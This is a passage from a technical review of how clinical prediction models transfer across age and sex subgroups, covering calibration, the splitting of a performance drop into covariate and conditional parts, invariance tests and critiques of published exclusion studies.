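The outcome may be more common in some groups than in others. If 1% of the youngest quarter and 12% of the oldest have a heart attack, a rule that forecasts no heart attacks is 99% accurate among the youngest and 88% among the oldest. The team should therefore report a ranking measure, such as the c-statistic, and calibration, which is the agreement between forecast and observed risks.

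A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. In the Utrecht registry, one of the 14 sources that de Winkel and colleagues left out, the c-statistic was 0.76, slightly above average, so the model ranked patients well. But the calibration intercept was −1.03, which means the forecast odds of a poor outcome were nearly three times too high. Lowering all the forecasts by a constant on the log-odds scale would correct most of this error.

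Ranking measures also depend on who is in the group. Age does little to rank people who are all about the same age, so the c-statistic tends to be lower within an age quarter than in the whole sample, even for a perfect model. De Winkel and colleagues therefore also calculate the c-statistic that a model would have in each study if its forecasts were exactly right. In one trial that enrolled only patients in good condition, this calculated value was 0.68 and the observed value was 0.71, so the model did as well as could be expected. In the study with the observed value of 0.52, the calculated value was 0.78. De Winkel and colleagues attribute that failure to the mix of patients, but the gap suggests instead that the predictors worked differently there.

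**Performance may drop because the model has less training data.** *Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech* (2026) trained models on one sex at a time, using half the available data. These models generally performed worse than models trained on both sexes, though not significantly. A mixed-sex training set of the same size would have shown whether having less data was responsible.

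*REVELIO* (2025), which estimates mental workload from body signals and eye movements, trained models on one sex and tested them on the other, with and without matched training sizes. Of the 24 comparisons, 22 showed no significant difference. In tests that leave out whole tasks, such as driving or a video game, the study also separates the effect of the amount of training data from the effect of its variety. Adding more data from the same mix of tasks changed the c-statistic by 0.004 on average. Replacing one task with a mixture of the same size changed it by between −0.17 and +0.51.

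For rare outcomes, the team should match the number of heart attacks rather than the number of people. Suppose each cell of the large sample holds 5,000 people, with risks of 1%, 2%, 5% and 12% from youngest to oldest. To test on women in the oldest quarter, the team could compare three models on the same 1,000 women:

- one trained on the other 4,000 women in the cell, of whom 480 had a heart attack;
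- one trained on 12,000 people from the other seven cells, where the average risk is 4%, so that they also include about 480 heart attacks;
- one trained on all 35,000 people in the other seven cells.

The gap between the models with 480 heart attacks each mainly reflects differences between the groups, while the gap between the models trained on 12,000 and 35,000 people reflects the amount of data. The team can use the whole cell by rotating which 1,000 women are in the test set.

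The result also depends on the type of model. *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* (2022) varied the proportion of women in training data for detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. This had no significant effect on logistic regression but affected a neural network more strongly. A drop in accuracy for one model on one dataset therefore might not appear with another model.

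### Dividing a drop into covariate and conditional parts

The controls above show whether a drop needs explaining. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, estimate how much of it comes from each type of shift. Let $P$ be the training group, $Q$ the held-out group, and $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ the model's average error among people with inputs $x$ in each. Since these can only be compared at inputs that occur in both groups, the method uses a shared distribution $S$ that gives most weight to inputs common in both. The change in error is then

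$$E_Q[R_Q] - E_P[R_P] = \underbrace{E_S[R_P] - E_P[R_P]}_{\text{covariate, } P \to S} + \underbrace{E_S[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{conditional}} + \underbrace{E_Q[R_Q] - E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{covariate, } S \to Q}.$$

The conditional term measures the effect of changing the outcome's relationship to the inputs while holding the mix of inputs fixed. The covariate term $P \to S$ is large if the held-out group has more of the people the model already did badly on in training, in which case reweighting the training data may help. The other covariate term, $S \to Q$, is large if the model does badly on people rarely or never seen in training, in which case new data is needed.

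Cai and colleagues set the density of $S$ proportional to $pq/(p+q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the input densities in groups $P$ and $Q$. To estimate the terms, they train a classifier to predict a person's group from the inputs. When the groups are the same size, they weight each person in $P$ by the estimated probability of belonging to $Q$, and each person in $Q$ by the estimated probability of belonging to $P$.

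Suppose the team trains on women, 30% of whom have high blood pressure, and tests on men, 60% of whom do. The risk of a heart attack is 12.5% for women with high blood pressure, 20% for men with it, and 5% for everyone else. The model predicts the women's risks for both groups: 12.5% with high blood pressure and 5% without. Its mean squared error is 0.066 on women and 0.118 on men. In the shared distribution, 44% of people have high blood pressure, and the formula's three terms account, in order, for 17%, 47% and 36% of the increase in error.

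These shares depend on the choice of $S$. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses a simpler two-term formula, which measures the conditional part on the held-out group's mix of inputs. With that formula, the conditional part accounts for 65% of the increase in the same example, instead of 47%. The split is therefore a rough guide.

A conditional term can be negative even when the model is wrong. In the first section's example of pure conditional shift, the model fitted to men overstates the risk of women with high blood pressure. Its squared error still falls, from 0.115 on men to 0.088 on women, because the outcome is rarer in women, which makes a low squared error easier to achieve.

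Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data, predicting who has a job. They trained a model in West Virginia without education as an input. Its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland, where education levels are different. The method attributed 6.3 percentage points of the fall to the conditional term and about 2 to the covariate terms. Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

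Another of their models was trained only on people aged 25 or under. On the general population, the $S \to Q$ covariate term was 17.2 points and the conditional term was −0.01. The conditional term had to be near zero because age was an input, so the shared distribution contained only people aged 25 or under, drawn from the same population on both sides. Any change in the relationship between the inputs and employment after 25 became part of the covariate term, so the result does not show whether that relationship is the same at every age. To look for conditional shifts between age quarters, the team has to leave age out of the inputs that define $S$, which the method allows. The conditional term will then include any direct effect of age.

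The method compares only two groups at a time, so with eight cells, the team could compare each cell with the other seven combined. The team should also decide in advance the smallest cell and the smallest performance drop worth explaining, as *Who experiences large model decay and why?* requires.

### Reading gaps between groups through causal diagrams

Even the best possible model can perform unequally across groups. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) draw causal diagrams of how group membership, inputs and outcome might be related, and work out what each implies for the best possible model. None of the diagrams guarantees equal performance, but some imply that the gap will disappear if the team compares people who are alike in a certain respect.

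| What differs between groups | Compare people with the same |
|---|---|
| Only the distribution of the inputs (covariate shift) | inputs |
| Only how common the outcome is, with the same inputs among people who share an outcome (label shift) | outcome, if group membership is not an input |
| The outcome's distribution given the inputs (outcome shift) | forecast, if the model is the best possible and uses group membership |
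| The inputs among people who share an outcome, for instance if heart disease causes different symptoms in women (presentation shift) | forecast, under the same conditions |

In the first section's example of covariate shift, 600 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women have high blood pressure, and men and women with the same blood pressure status have the same risk of a heart attack. A model that flags everyone with high blood pressure catches 120 of the men's 140 heart attacks (86%) but only 60 of the women's 95 (63%). The model's forecasts are exactly right for both groups, and the gap exists only because a larger share of the women's heart attacks occur without high blood pressure.

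Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted comparison to detect such cases. The team takes the whole population and weights each person by the probability that someone with those inputs is a woman. The weight is one third for people with high blood pressure and 700/1,100 for the rest. The weighted population has 60 heart attacks among people with high blood pressure and 35 among the rest, so the model catches 63% of them, the same share as among the women. A difference that remained after weighting would have been evidence of a conditional shift.

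They applied this to census data with groups defined by race and ethnicity. Matching on the inputs explained much of the gap between the groups when predicting income, but generally not when predicting enrolment in public health insurance. For enrolment, adding group membership to the inputs improved the forecasts for nearly every group.

A bad model can pass the weighted comparison. A model that makes absurd forecasts from blood pressure alone would pass because it would be equally wrong for men and women with the same blood pressure. The comparison also provides little information when the inputs almost reveal the group. Even with age removed, a long list of diagnoses and prescriptions may identify a person's age quarter quite well, leaving few comparable people in other quarters.

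### Testing for invariance directly

The team can test whether the same relationship fits every cell, instead of looking at errors on a held-out group. Peters and colleagues propose two tests for linear models, and ICP applies one of them to every set of inputs.

The Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, checks whether a regression fitted elsewhere also fits a given cell. For a set $S$ of inputs:

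1. Leave out cell $e$ and fit a regression of the outcome on $S$ to everyone else.
2. Predict the outcomes of the $n_e$ people in the cell, and collect the prediction errors in a vector $D$.
3. Calculate

$$F = \frac{D^{\top} \Sigma_D^{-1} D}{\hat\sigma^2\, n_e},$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the error variance outside the cell and $\Sigma_D$ allows for uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. In a large sample, $F$ is roughly the mean squared error inside the cell divided by that outside.

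4. If $S$ is invariant and the errors are normal, $F$ follows an F distribution with $n_e$ and $n_{-e} - |S| - 1$ degrees of freedom, where $n_{-e}$ is the number of people outside the cell. Use it to find the p-value.
5. Repeat for every cell, and reject $S$ if any p-value is below $\alpha/|\mathcal{E}|$ (0.6% for the eight cells).

The other test is faster because it needs only one regression for each set:

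1. Fit a regression of the outcome on $S$ to everyone, and calculate each person's residual, the outcome minus the fitted value.
2. For each cell, use a t-test to compare the mean residual with that of everyone else, and an F-test to compare the variances.
3. Multiply the smallest p-value for the means by the number of cells, and do the same for the variances.
4. Reject $S$ if twice the smaller of these two numbers is below $\alpha$.

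In the age example, the residual test rejects the pair $X_1, X_2$. The mean residual is zero in every quarter, but the residual variance rises from 0.60 in the youngest quarter to 1.34 in the oldest. With $X_1$ alone, the variance is 1 in every quarter, so $X_1$ passes.

In the mirror case, where the slope of $X_2$ is 1 for men and −1 for women, the same test fails at any sample size. The slopes cancel in the pooled regression and the residuals have mean 0 and variance 1 in all eight cells, so the test has no difference to detect.

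The Chow test does better, but only slightly if it compares one cell at a time. Leaving out one cell of women still leaves three others in the training data, so the error rises only from 0.99 in training to 1.10 in the left-out cell. That ratio of 1.11 is hard to detect in a small sample. With 250 people per cell, $F$ has to exceed about 1.26, and each cell has roughly a one-in-ten chance of doing so. With 5,000 per cell, the threshold is about 1.05, and the test would almost certainly reject the pair.

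The separate regressions described earlier make the instability obvious even in small cells. The coefficient of $X_2$ is 0.5 for men and −0.5 for women, with a standard error of only 0.03 in a cell of 250 people. The team should therefore plot each cell's coefficients with confidence intervals, even if every held-out error looks acceptable.

But a varying coefficient does not identify the unstable input. When the regression includes both inputs, the coefficient of $X_1$ also changes across the age quarters (0.2, 0.5, 1 and 0.5), even though $X_1$ has the same effect on the outcome at every age. It changes because $X_2$ accounts for a varying share of the prediction. When $X_1$ is the only input, its coefficient is 1 in every quarter. ICP therefore tests whole sets of inputs rather than single coefficients.

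A heart attack is a yes-or-no outcome, so the team would use logistic regression, for which Peters and colleagues suggest comparing mean residuals across environments. That test alone would miss both of the patterns above, since a model can be right on average in every cell while giving an input the wrong weight. The team should also compare the logistic coefficients, or check calibration within bands of forecast risk in each cell.

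### What to report

For each cell, a reader needs the error with a confidence interval, the number of people and heart attacks, and, if the cell is large enough, the error of a model trained within it. The average over cells is not enough. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes that some benchmarks focus on the average and others on the worst group, so results may not be comparable unless papers report both.

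Even the worst cell can point to the wrong model. Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, give an example with coloured digits, in which colour agrees with the label 90%, 85% and 80% of the time in three environments. A model that uses only colour has a worst error of 20%, while one that uses only shape has an error of 25% everywhere. They propose adding part of the gap between the worst and best errors,

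$$\text{worst} + \frac{\text{worst} - \text{best}}{N-2},$$

where $N$ is the number of environments. For the three environments this gives 30% for the colour model and 25% for the shape model, so the stable model wins.

With eight cells, however, the measure adds only a sixth of the gap to the worst error. If the colour model's errors still ranged from 10% to 20%, it would have the best score, at 21.7%. Hwang and colleagues justify the measure partly by assuming that environments are random draws, so that having more of them gives a better idea of the worst possible error. Neighbouring age groups do not fit that assumption well, so it is safer to report the worst error and the gap separately.

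The spread between cells also needs correcting for chance. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the usual measures exaggerate differences between groups, especially small ones. If $\sigma_k$ is the standard error in group $k$ and there are $K$ groups, then

$$E[\text{observed variance}] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \sigma_k^2.$$

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of catching each heart attack in every cell of the clinic with 2,000 patients, where the women's cells have 15 heart attacks each and the men's have 10. Sampling error alone would give the observed rates a standard deviation of about 0.12 across the eight cells, and the best and worst cells would typically differ by about 0.3. Subtracting the average squared standard error from the observed variance removes this bias. Ordinary bootstrap intervals for the spread remain biased because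 resampling adds more noise, so Lum and colleagues derive a further correction. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* recommends meta-analysis for the same purpose because it separates sampling error within centres from real differences between them.

Finally, the report should explain how the team chose its model and settings, such as the strength of IRM's penalty. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognizing human activities from sensors, distinguishes between selecting a model by its accuracy on held-back data from the training environments and selecting it by its accuracy on the test environment. The second method, called oracle selection, leaks information about the test and makes the results too optimistic.

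*How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) defends using data from the test environment to select a model, because spurious features often predict better than stable ones within the training environments, and selecting on those environments can therefore favor the wrong model. It adds that nobody should deploy a model without checking it on some data from its intended setting. Using test data this way is reasonable if the team wants a model for a particular group and has outcomes for some of its members. But if the held-out cell stands in for unfamiliar people, using its outcomes to choose the model defeats the purpose of the test.

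A compromise is to leave out each training cell in turn while choosing the settings, and to keep the final test cell out entirely. This is closer to the real task, but may not produce better choices. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) describes a selection rule of this kind that was developed on two image benchmarks, fixed, and then applied to 14 test environments from two others. Its accuracy was on average 0.1 percentage points higher than that of choosing by accuracy on pooled training environments (95% interval −0.7 to +1.0), and it did worse in nine of the 14. The team could therefore use either rule, as long as it fixes the rule before looking at the held-out cells and reports which one it used.

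## What exclusion tests and multi-group tests have found

Most published tests of this kind use medical data, and most report the c-statistic, usually called AUC (area under the curve), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Scores from before 2025 describe the neural networks and decision forests of their time, and a current model might transfer better or worse. The older studies are still useful for judging test designs, because a design that could not detect an unstable relationship in 2018 cannot detect one now.

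### Leaving out one sex or one age range

Wang, Erus and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Machine Learning Diagnostic Models to New Populations*, pooled brain scans and other data on 15,363 people from 20 studies. In one test, a neural network trained only on men detected Alzheimer's disease in women with a c-statistic of 0.928, compared with 0.942 for a network trained on women. Excluding women from training therefore lowered the c-statistic by 0.014, a small but statistically significant difference. The choice of model mattered more: an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several neural networks and random forests, reached 0.957 on women after training only on men, outperforming even the single network trained on women.

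Age made a larger difference. A network trained on people aged 80 or over had a c-statistic of 0.825 on people aged 65 or under, compared with 0.935 for one trained on the younger group, so the lower score is not just because younger people are harder to classify. But the age groups may differ in size, and part of the loss may come from the amount of training data. The test also cannot show whether the signs of Alzheimer's disease differ between ages 60 and 85 or the network just was not trained on brains like those of 60-year-olds.

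A small training group can cause a low score on such a test. Only 1.34% of the people in the Alzheimer's data were Asian. A neural network trained on this group scored 0.365 on White participants, which is worse than guessing, while the ensemble scored 0.793. Much of the network's failure therefore probably came from how it learned from a small sample rather than from a difference in the disease between the two groups.

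Wang and colleagues also measured how far apart the groups' data were. The data differed more between men and women than between ethnic groups or contributing studies, yet transfer from men to women reduced performance by almost nothing. The measure used features from a network trained to distinguish the groups, so it would pick up any difference between men and women, including those unrelated to Alzheimer's disease. A large difference in the inputs is therefore a poor guide to how much excluding a group will reduce performance.

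Their results also complicate the use of a control from the previous section, the model trained within the held-out group. They combined data from one group with 10% of the data from another, and tuned the weight of each part. A model trained mainly on people aged 70 to 75, plus 10% of the data from people aged 65 to 70, reached 0.971 on the younger group. A model trained on all the available data from the younger group reached only 0.924. The control is therefore not an upper limit on performance, and a transferred model can match it simply because the control had too little data.

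Thiagarajan, Rajan and Sattigeri (2018), in *Understanding Behavior of Clinical Models under Domain Shifts*, reported greater difficulty. They used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, and trained a neural network on 76 measurements to detect whether a patient had any of a chosen set of diseases. In one test they trained on men and tested on women, and in another they trained on patients aged 60 or over and tested on younger ones. They scored the model by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the patients ranked highest have the disease. Scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.9 across the shifts in age, gender and race, and they listed both of these tests among the hard cases. About 60% of the patients in each dataset counted as positive, so a random ranking would score between 0.5 and 0.6.

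However, the definition of a positive case also changed between the two populations. For the older patients, it covered coronary artery disease, disorders of fat metabolism and ordinary high blood pressure. For the younger patients, Thiagarajan and colleagues added chronic kidney disease and secondary hypertension, because these often occurred with the original conditions in that group. A patient with kidney disease alone therefore counted as negative in training and positive in testing. Suppose 600 younger patients are positive, and 150 of them have only the added diseases. A perfect detector of the original three conditions would find 450 of the 600, or 75%, even if every disease looked the same at every age. The test from men to women has the same problem, because coronary artery disease was added to the positive class for women only.

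This doesn't prove that the new definitions caused the low scores. In other tests, Thiagarajan and colleagues added diseases to the positive class without changing the population, and the network still did well. But the demographic tests changed both the population and the definition of the positive class, and separating the two effects would have required a run with one fixed definition. The researchers also chose the sets of diseases to differ between groups, and describe the results as the worst case for each scenario.

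The contrast between age groups is more striking in seizure detection. In *Weak supervision as an efficient approach for automated seizure detection in electroencephalography*, Saab, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) trained one neural network on recordings of children's brain activity and another on recordings of adults'. With 12-second clips, the c-statistic fell by 0.26 when the children's model was tested on adults, but by only 0.04 when the adults' model was tested on children. One possible explanation is that a model learns more general patterns from adult data.

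With clips of 60 seconds, the order reverses:

| Clip length | Trained on children, tested on adults | Trained on adults, tested on children |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 26 points lower | 4 points lower |
| 60 seconds | 7 points lower | 14 points lower |

Both rows use the same patients and hospitals, so the asymmetry cannot be a fixed property of the two populations. Saab and colleagues suggest that adults more often have seizures that start in one part of the brain and develop slowly, which a short clip may miss. The drop of 4 points may also be partly chance. With 52 seizures in the children's test set, a c-statistic near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03 by a standard approximation.

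The children came from one hospital and the adults from another, so the two groups differed in hospital and in who marked the seizures, as well as in age. In a separate experiment, a model trained on a public dataset from Temple University Hospital scored 24 points lower on recordings from the two hospitals than the model trained on those hospitals' own data. On the Temple recordings, the model trained on the two hospitals' data scored 4 points lower than the Temple model. The Temple dataset was much smaller, which probably explains part of the difference, but a change of institution can evidently lower scores about as much as a change from children to adults.

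### An exclusion test scored on everyone

The stroke test from the first section, which trains only on people aged 32 or under, is one of 15 in *What LLMs Know but Don't Say* (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents a method for repairing models fitted to unrepresentative data. The method takes the probabilities that a language model assigns to words such as "positive" and "negative" when it completes a sentence about an input's effect, and uses them as prior beliefs about the weights in a regression. To make the training data unrepresentative, each test removes the examples in which one feature falls within a certain range.

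Both columns in their table of results give scores on the same test set, a random fifth of the whole population. The first column is for a model trained on the restricted data, and the second is for one trained on a random sample of everyone. The table therefore doesn't make the usual comparison between familiar and unfamiliar people, although it looks as if it does. For stroke, the scores are 0.608 and 0.842. For a dataset on credit problems, with training restricted to people aged 31 or under, they are 0.710 and 0.790.

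The difference between the columns is the cost, averaged over the whole population, of having trained on a narrow group. It is not the error on the excluded people. The earlier age example shows how far apart these can be. A model trained on the three youngest quarters had a mean squared error of 0.70 on them and 2.14 on the oldest quarter. On a test set drawn from all ages its error is

$$\tfrac{3}{4}(0.70) + \tfrac{1}{4}(2.14) = 1.06,$$

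compared with 0.93 for a model trained on everyone. The ordinary exclusion test therefore shows a rise of 1.44, and the test on the whole population a rise of 0.13. Both are correct, but a reader who took the second number for the first would badly underestimate what happens to the oldest people.

Rezaeimanesh and colleagues did not match training set sizes either, and the restricted set is always a subset of the full one. Strokes are rare before age 33, so the restricted stroke data probably also contain very few cases.

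A drop in accuracy may have little to do with changing relationships between predictors and outcome, as an example from outside medicine shows. When all hours with air temperatures above 13.51°C were removed from a power plant's data, the squared error in forecasting its electrical output rose from 21 to 515. Adding a weak prior that discourages large weights, and uses no knowledge of power plants, brought the error back down to 24. Almost all of the drop in accuracy therefore came from how the regression was fitted rather than from a different relationship in warm weather. For stroke, the same prior raised the c-statistic only from 0.608 to 0.618.

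The descriptions of the splits also conflict. For 508 patients with head and neck cancer, the restricted model was trained on patients aged 75 or under according to one passage, and 75 or over according to another. The c-statistic fell from 0.998 to 0.542. A drop that large would be surprising if the team had removed only the oldest patients, but much less so if it had trained only on them. Anyone who wants to use the result would first have to check the code to see which group was used.

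### Changing the share of men and women

Some studies keep the size of the training set roughly fixed and vary the share of women from 0% to 100%. The 0% and 100% settings are ordinary exclusion tests, and the settings in between show how quickly the harm from excluding a group disappears as its members are added back.

In the earlier example where the slope of the laboratory value $X_2$ is 1 for men and −1 for women, ordinary least squares gives these errors:

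| Share of women in training | Error on men | Error on women |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| 25% | 0.71 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 1.50 | 0.71 |
| 100% | 3.50 | 0.50 |

The two columns cross in an X when plotted against the share of women. In the example where the slope depends on age instead, both columns would contain 0.93 in every row, so flat lines do not rule out an unstable input.

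*Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, the 2022 study of Alzheimer's disease from the previous section, found flat lines for logistic regression, which used age and three brain volumes. Its neural network, trained on whole scans, generally did better on both women and men when the training data included more women, a pattern that is neither flat nor an X. Every statistically significant improvement was in predicting which people with mild memory problems would develop Alzheimer's disease. The training data contained only healthy people and people who already had the disease.

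This may be because women in such studies show the disease more clearly and so make better training examples. Whatever the cause, the result shows that the mix of groups in a training set can affect performance through the quality of the examples as well as through differences between the groups. When the same researchers varied age, having more young people in the training set improved performance on young test subjects and tended to reduce it on older ones, though most of these effects were not significant.

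Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection*, repeated the design on 1,179 skin lesions that doctors in Brazil had photographed with smartphones. They compared a standard image network with logistic regression on ten hand-built features, such as asymmetry and colour. The share of women had no significant effect in any of the eight tests, one for each combination of model, sex and measure. The network still performed better on men, with an average c-statistic of 0.758 compared with 0.716 on women, a difference they report as significant.

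Both findings are weaker than they look. Each test set held 52 women, half of them with cancer, so a c-statistic near 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.07, and an effect of a few points could easily go unnoticed. For the network, Pedersen and colleagues trained 50 models but used only two of their five test sets, so the same few patients appear repeatedly in the results. Their significance test treats each run's score as an independent observation. The gap of 0.042 between men and women might reflect which patients happened to be in the two test sets.

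Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) did find an effect in a larger study, *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*. They started from 35,884 images taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. They built training sets with seven different shares of women and used an optimization program to keep everything else balanced. Half the lesions in each set were malignant, and half the patients of each sex were over 60. The test sets contained equal numbers of men and women.

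An ordinary network trained only on men did much better on men, and one trained only on women did somewhat better on women, roughly as in the X. Each training set held about 3,500 images. When 5% of them (around 175) came from men, the network did equally well on both sexes, but when 5% came from women, it still did substantially better on men.

A crossing pattern does not prove a conditional shift. A network trained on limited data may learn best the kinds of image it sees most often, even if a given visual feature means the same thing in both sexes. Raumanns and colleagues mention hair and skin texture as possible cues. They also applied their trained networks to two other collections, including the smartphone photographs that Pedersen and colleagues used. Overall performance fell, and the crossing pattern became weaker. In a second collection of dermatoscope images, the scores for men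 and women stayed much closer together. The sensitivity to the mix of sexes found in one archive therefore does not hold for skin cancer in general, which may be why the two studies disagree.

The results for age were different. Raumanns and colleagues divided patients into five brackets, from 50 or under to over 80, and trained the network on a mix weighted towards the young, an even mix and a mix weighted towards the old. In all three cases the network did best on the youngest bracket and worst on the oldest, even though the mix weighted towards the old contained only about 120 training images from the youngest bracket and about 820 from the oldest.

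A shortage of older patients in training cannot explain that. The most likely reason is that lesions are harder to classify on older skin, which has more wrinkles and uneven pigment. Training on younger patients and testing on older ones would have shown a large drop here, which could be mistaken for a failure to transfer between age groups. The comparison between mixes is also flawed, because the mix weighted towards older patients had 2,348 training images and the one weighted towards younger patients had 4,740. Raumanns and colleagues did no significance tests and present the results as exploratory.

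### Several age groups

*BEDS-Bench* tests seven types of model on MIMIC-III, the database that Thiagarajan and colleagues also used. Within each comparison, it cuts all the training sets to the same size, which rules out smaller training sets as a common explanation for a drop in performance. The main task is to use data from the first 24 hours of a stay to predict whether the patient will die in hospital.

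Training a model on one sex and testing it on the other made little difference to its performance. On women, a random forest trained on men had a c-statistic of 0.823, compared with 0.816 for one trained on women. On men, the forest trained on women had a c-statistic of 0.804, compared with 0.814 for the one trained on men. These differences are within sampling error, and the other models gave similar results.

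The groups of men and women also include newborns, who make up about 17% of the patients. Only 0.5% of the newborns died, compared with 13.3% of the adults. A model that only distinguished newborns from adults would have a c-statistic of about 0.59, and it would transfer perfectly from men to women. The benchmark's results for the two sexes therefore make transfer look easier than it would be among adults alone.

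The age comparison uses adults only. The next table shows c-statistics on two of the benchmark's tasks for models trained on patients aged 50 or under.

| Age of test patients | Share who died | Death: random forest | Death: logistic regression | Stay over 3 more days: random forest | Stay over 3 more days: logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or under | 7.2% | 0.784 | 0.767 | 0.757 | 0.722 |
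| 50–60 | 9.7% | 0.790 | 0.757 | 0.772 | 0.699 |
| 60–70 | 11.9% | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.752 | 0.670 |
| 70–80 | 14.6% | 0.706 | 0.661 | 0.716 | 0.640 |
| Over 80 | 19.9% | 0.623 | 0.611 | 0.713 | 0.558 |

Five age bands are more informative than a single split at 50 would be, since a single number for transfer from young to old would hide differences between ages, models and tasks. The random forest's forecasts of death hold up until age 60 and then get worse, while logistic regression's decline at every step. The size of the drop also depends on the task. When forecasting a long stay, the forest loses only 0.044 between the youngest and oldest patients, while logistic regression loses 0.164.

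The benchmark reports no models trained on the older bands, so the table cannot show how much of the drop is due to transfer. In the same benchmark, a random forest trained on adults of all ages had a c-statistic of 0.736 for deaths among adults in general, lower than the 0.784 in the first row. Some of the drop may therefore occur because deaths among older patients are hard to predict, even for a model trained on many of them. Thiagarajan and colleagues found transfer from old to young difficult in the same database, but *BEDS-Bench* does not report that direction, so the two studies do not settle which direction is worse.

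The benchmark also measures calibration, as the average gap between forecast and observed risk within bands of forecast risk. For the random forest, the gap grows from 0.12 among the youngest patients to 0.26 among the oldest. But even 0.12 is poor, because forecasting a 7.2% risk for everyone in the youngest group would give a gap of about zero. Models this badly calibrated even in the youngest group cannot show much about how calibration changes with age.

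In the sleep task of *WOODS*, a network classifies stages of sleep from the brain recordings of people in four age groups. Ordinary training gave 72.5% accuracy on familiar age groups and 67.3% on unfamiliar ones, a gap of 5.2 percentage points. In a similar task from the same benchmark, the five environments are recording machines instead of age groups, and the gap is 12.3 points. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the contrast is a reason not to use age groups as a stand-in for every kind of change, since a model that passes the age test could still fail when a clinic buys new equipment. The 5.2-point gap also combines all the age groups, so we can't tell from it whether the oldest sleepers account for most of the drop.

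### Whether a model can recognize an unfamiliar group

*BEDS-Bench* also tests whether models are less confident about patients unlike those in their training data, which would help doctors know when to distrust a prediction. It uses another c-statistic to measure how well low confidence separates unfamiliar patients from familiar ones. When the two groups are men and women, the c-statistic is about 0.5 for every model, so confidence separates them about as well as chance would.

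The benchmark paper argues convincingly that this is not a failure, although earlier researchers had counted it as one, because a model that forecasts equally well for both sexes has no reason to be less confident about one of them. For patients over 80, both the random forest and the recurrent neural network forecast death less accurately, but the random forest scored 0.778 on this measure and the recurrent neural network only 0.488.

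Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, start from the same distinction between changes that harm a model and changes that don't. They want an alarm that reacts only to the harmful ones, before anyone knows the outcomes. One of their applications is forecasting death within 14 days among patients in general internal medicine. The method works as follows:

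1. Train a network whose last layer produces a range of plausible forecasts for each patient instead of a single one.
2. Take a batch of $m$ familiar patients, and let $\bar y_i$ be the network's average prediction for patient $i$. Draw $K$ alternative sets of predictions $\hat y_i^{(k)}$, and record the largest rate of disagreement,

$$\phi = \max_{k} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{\hat y_i^{(k)} \neq \bar y_i\}.$$

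3. Repeat this for many familiar batches to learn how large $\phi$ normally is.
4. Calculate $\phi$ for a batch of new patients, and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, the 95th percentile of the normal values.

If disagreement among familiar patients exceeds 12% in only one batch out of 20, a batch of women over 69 with 18% disagreement would trigger the alarm. The hospital would not need to keep the training data or wait two weeks to learn who had died.

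The alarm depends only on the inputs, though, so it cannot detect every harmful change. In the first section's example of pure conditional shift, high blood pressure is equally common in men and women. A model fitted to the men would therefore produce the same forecasts and the same disagreement for both groups while overstating the women's risk, and detecting this error requires outcomes from the new group. Nguyen and colleagues prove that their method detects harmful shifts, but the proof relies on assumptions about the kind of shift, and a case like this one must violate them.

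### Age crossed with gender

None of these studies splits age at its quantiles and crosses the resulting groups with gender, and none compares that design with single-attribute exclusion on the same data. They therefore provide no direct evidence that the crossed design reveals more than exclusion does.

Raumanns and colleagues come closest to testing combinations of age and sex, because they control both when they build their data. In the age experiments, every age bracket contains equal numbers of men and women. But they analyze the results by sex or by age, never by both together, so a weakness confined to women over 80, for example, would be averaged with the results for men of that age. Their age test set has 1,020 images, or about 100 for each combination of age bracket and sex. In a group that size, a c-statistic of 0.85 would have a standard error of about 0.04, which is small enough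 to detect a large problem but not a small one.

MIMIC-III is large enough for a proper comparison. Splitting its 36,909 adults into quarters by age would put about 9,200 people in each. Based on death rates in the benchmark's age bands, the youngest quarter would include roughly 700 deaths, perhaps 300 of them among women. If a model correctly predicts 80% of those women's deaths, the standard error of that rate is 0.023. Estimates for men and women in the older quarters would be more precise.

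Researchers could run the exclusion tests and the eight-cell analysis on the same models, but they would also need to know which models are unstable. They could plant an unstable input in the records, for instance by altering a laboratory value so that its link to death changes with age in one version of the data and with sex in another. They could also run the same models at several other hospitals and check which test better predicted where the models failed.

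## Do demographic splits create the shifts that invariance methods are built for?

Splitting by age and gender may produce subgroups that differ mostly in their inputs. Blood pressure, weight and smoking could vary between subgroups while people with the same inputs have the same risk in every subgroup. That would be pure covariate shift, which leaves invariance methods almost nothing to correct.

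Suppose that one cell differs from another only through a weight on the inputs, so that $q(x,y) = w(x)\,p(x,y)$. The weight cancels among people with the same inputs $x$, so $Q(Y \mid x) = P(Y \mid x)$ and the best forecast for each person is the same in both cells. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) makes this point about groups that are reweightings of one another. It holds as long as the weights do not also depend on the outcome.

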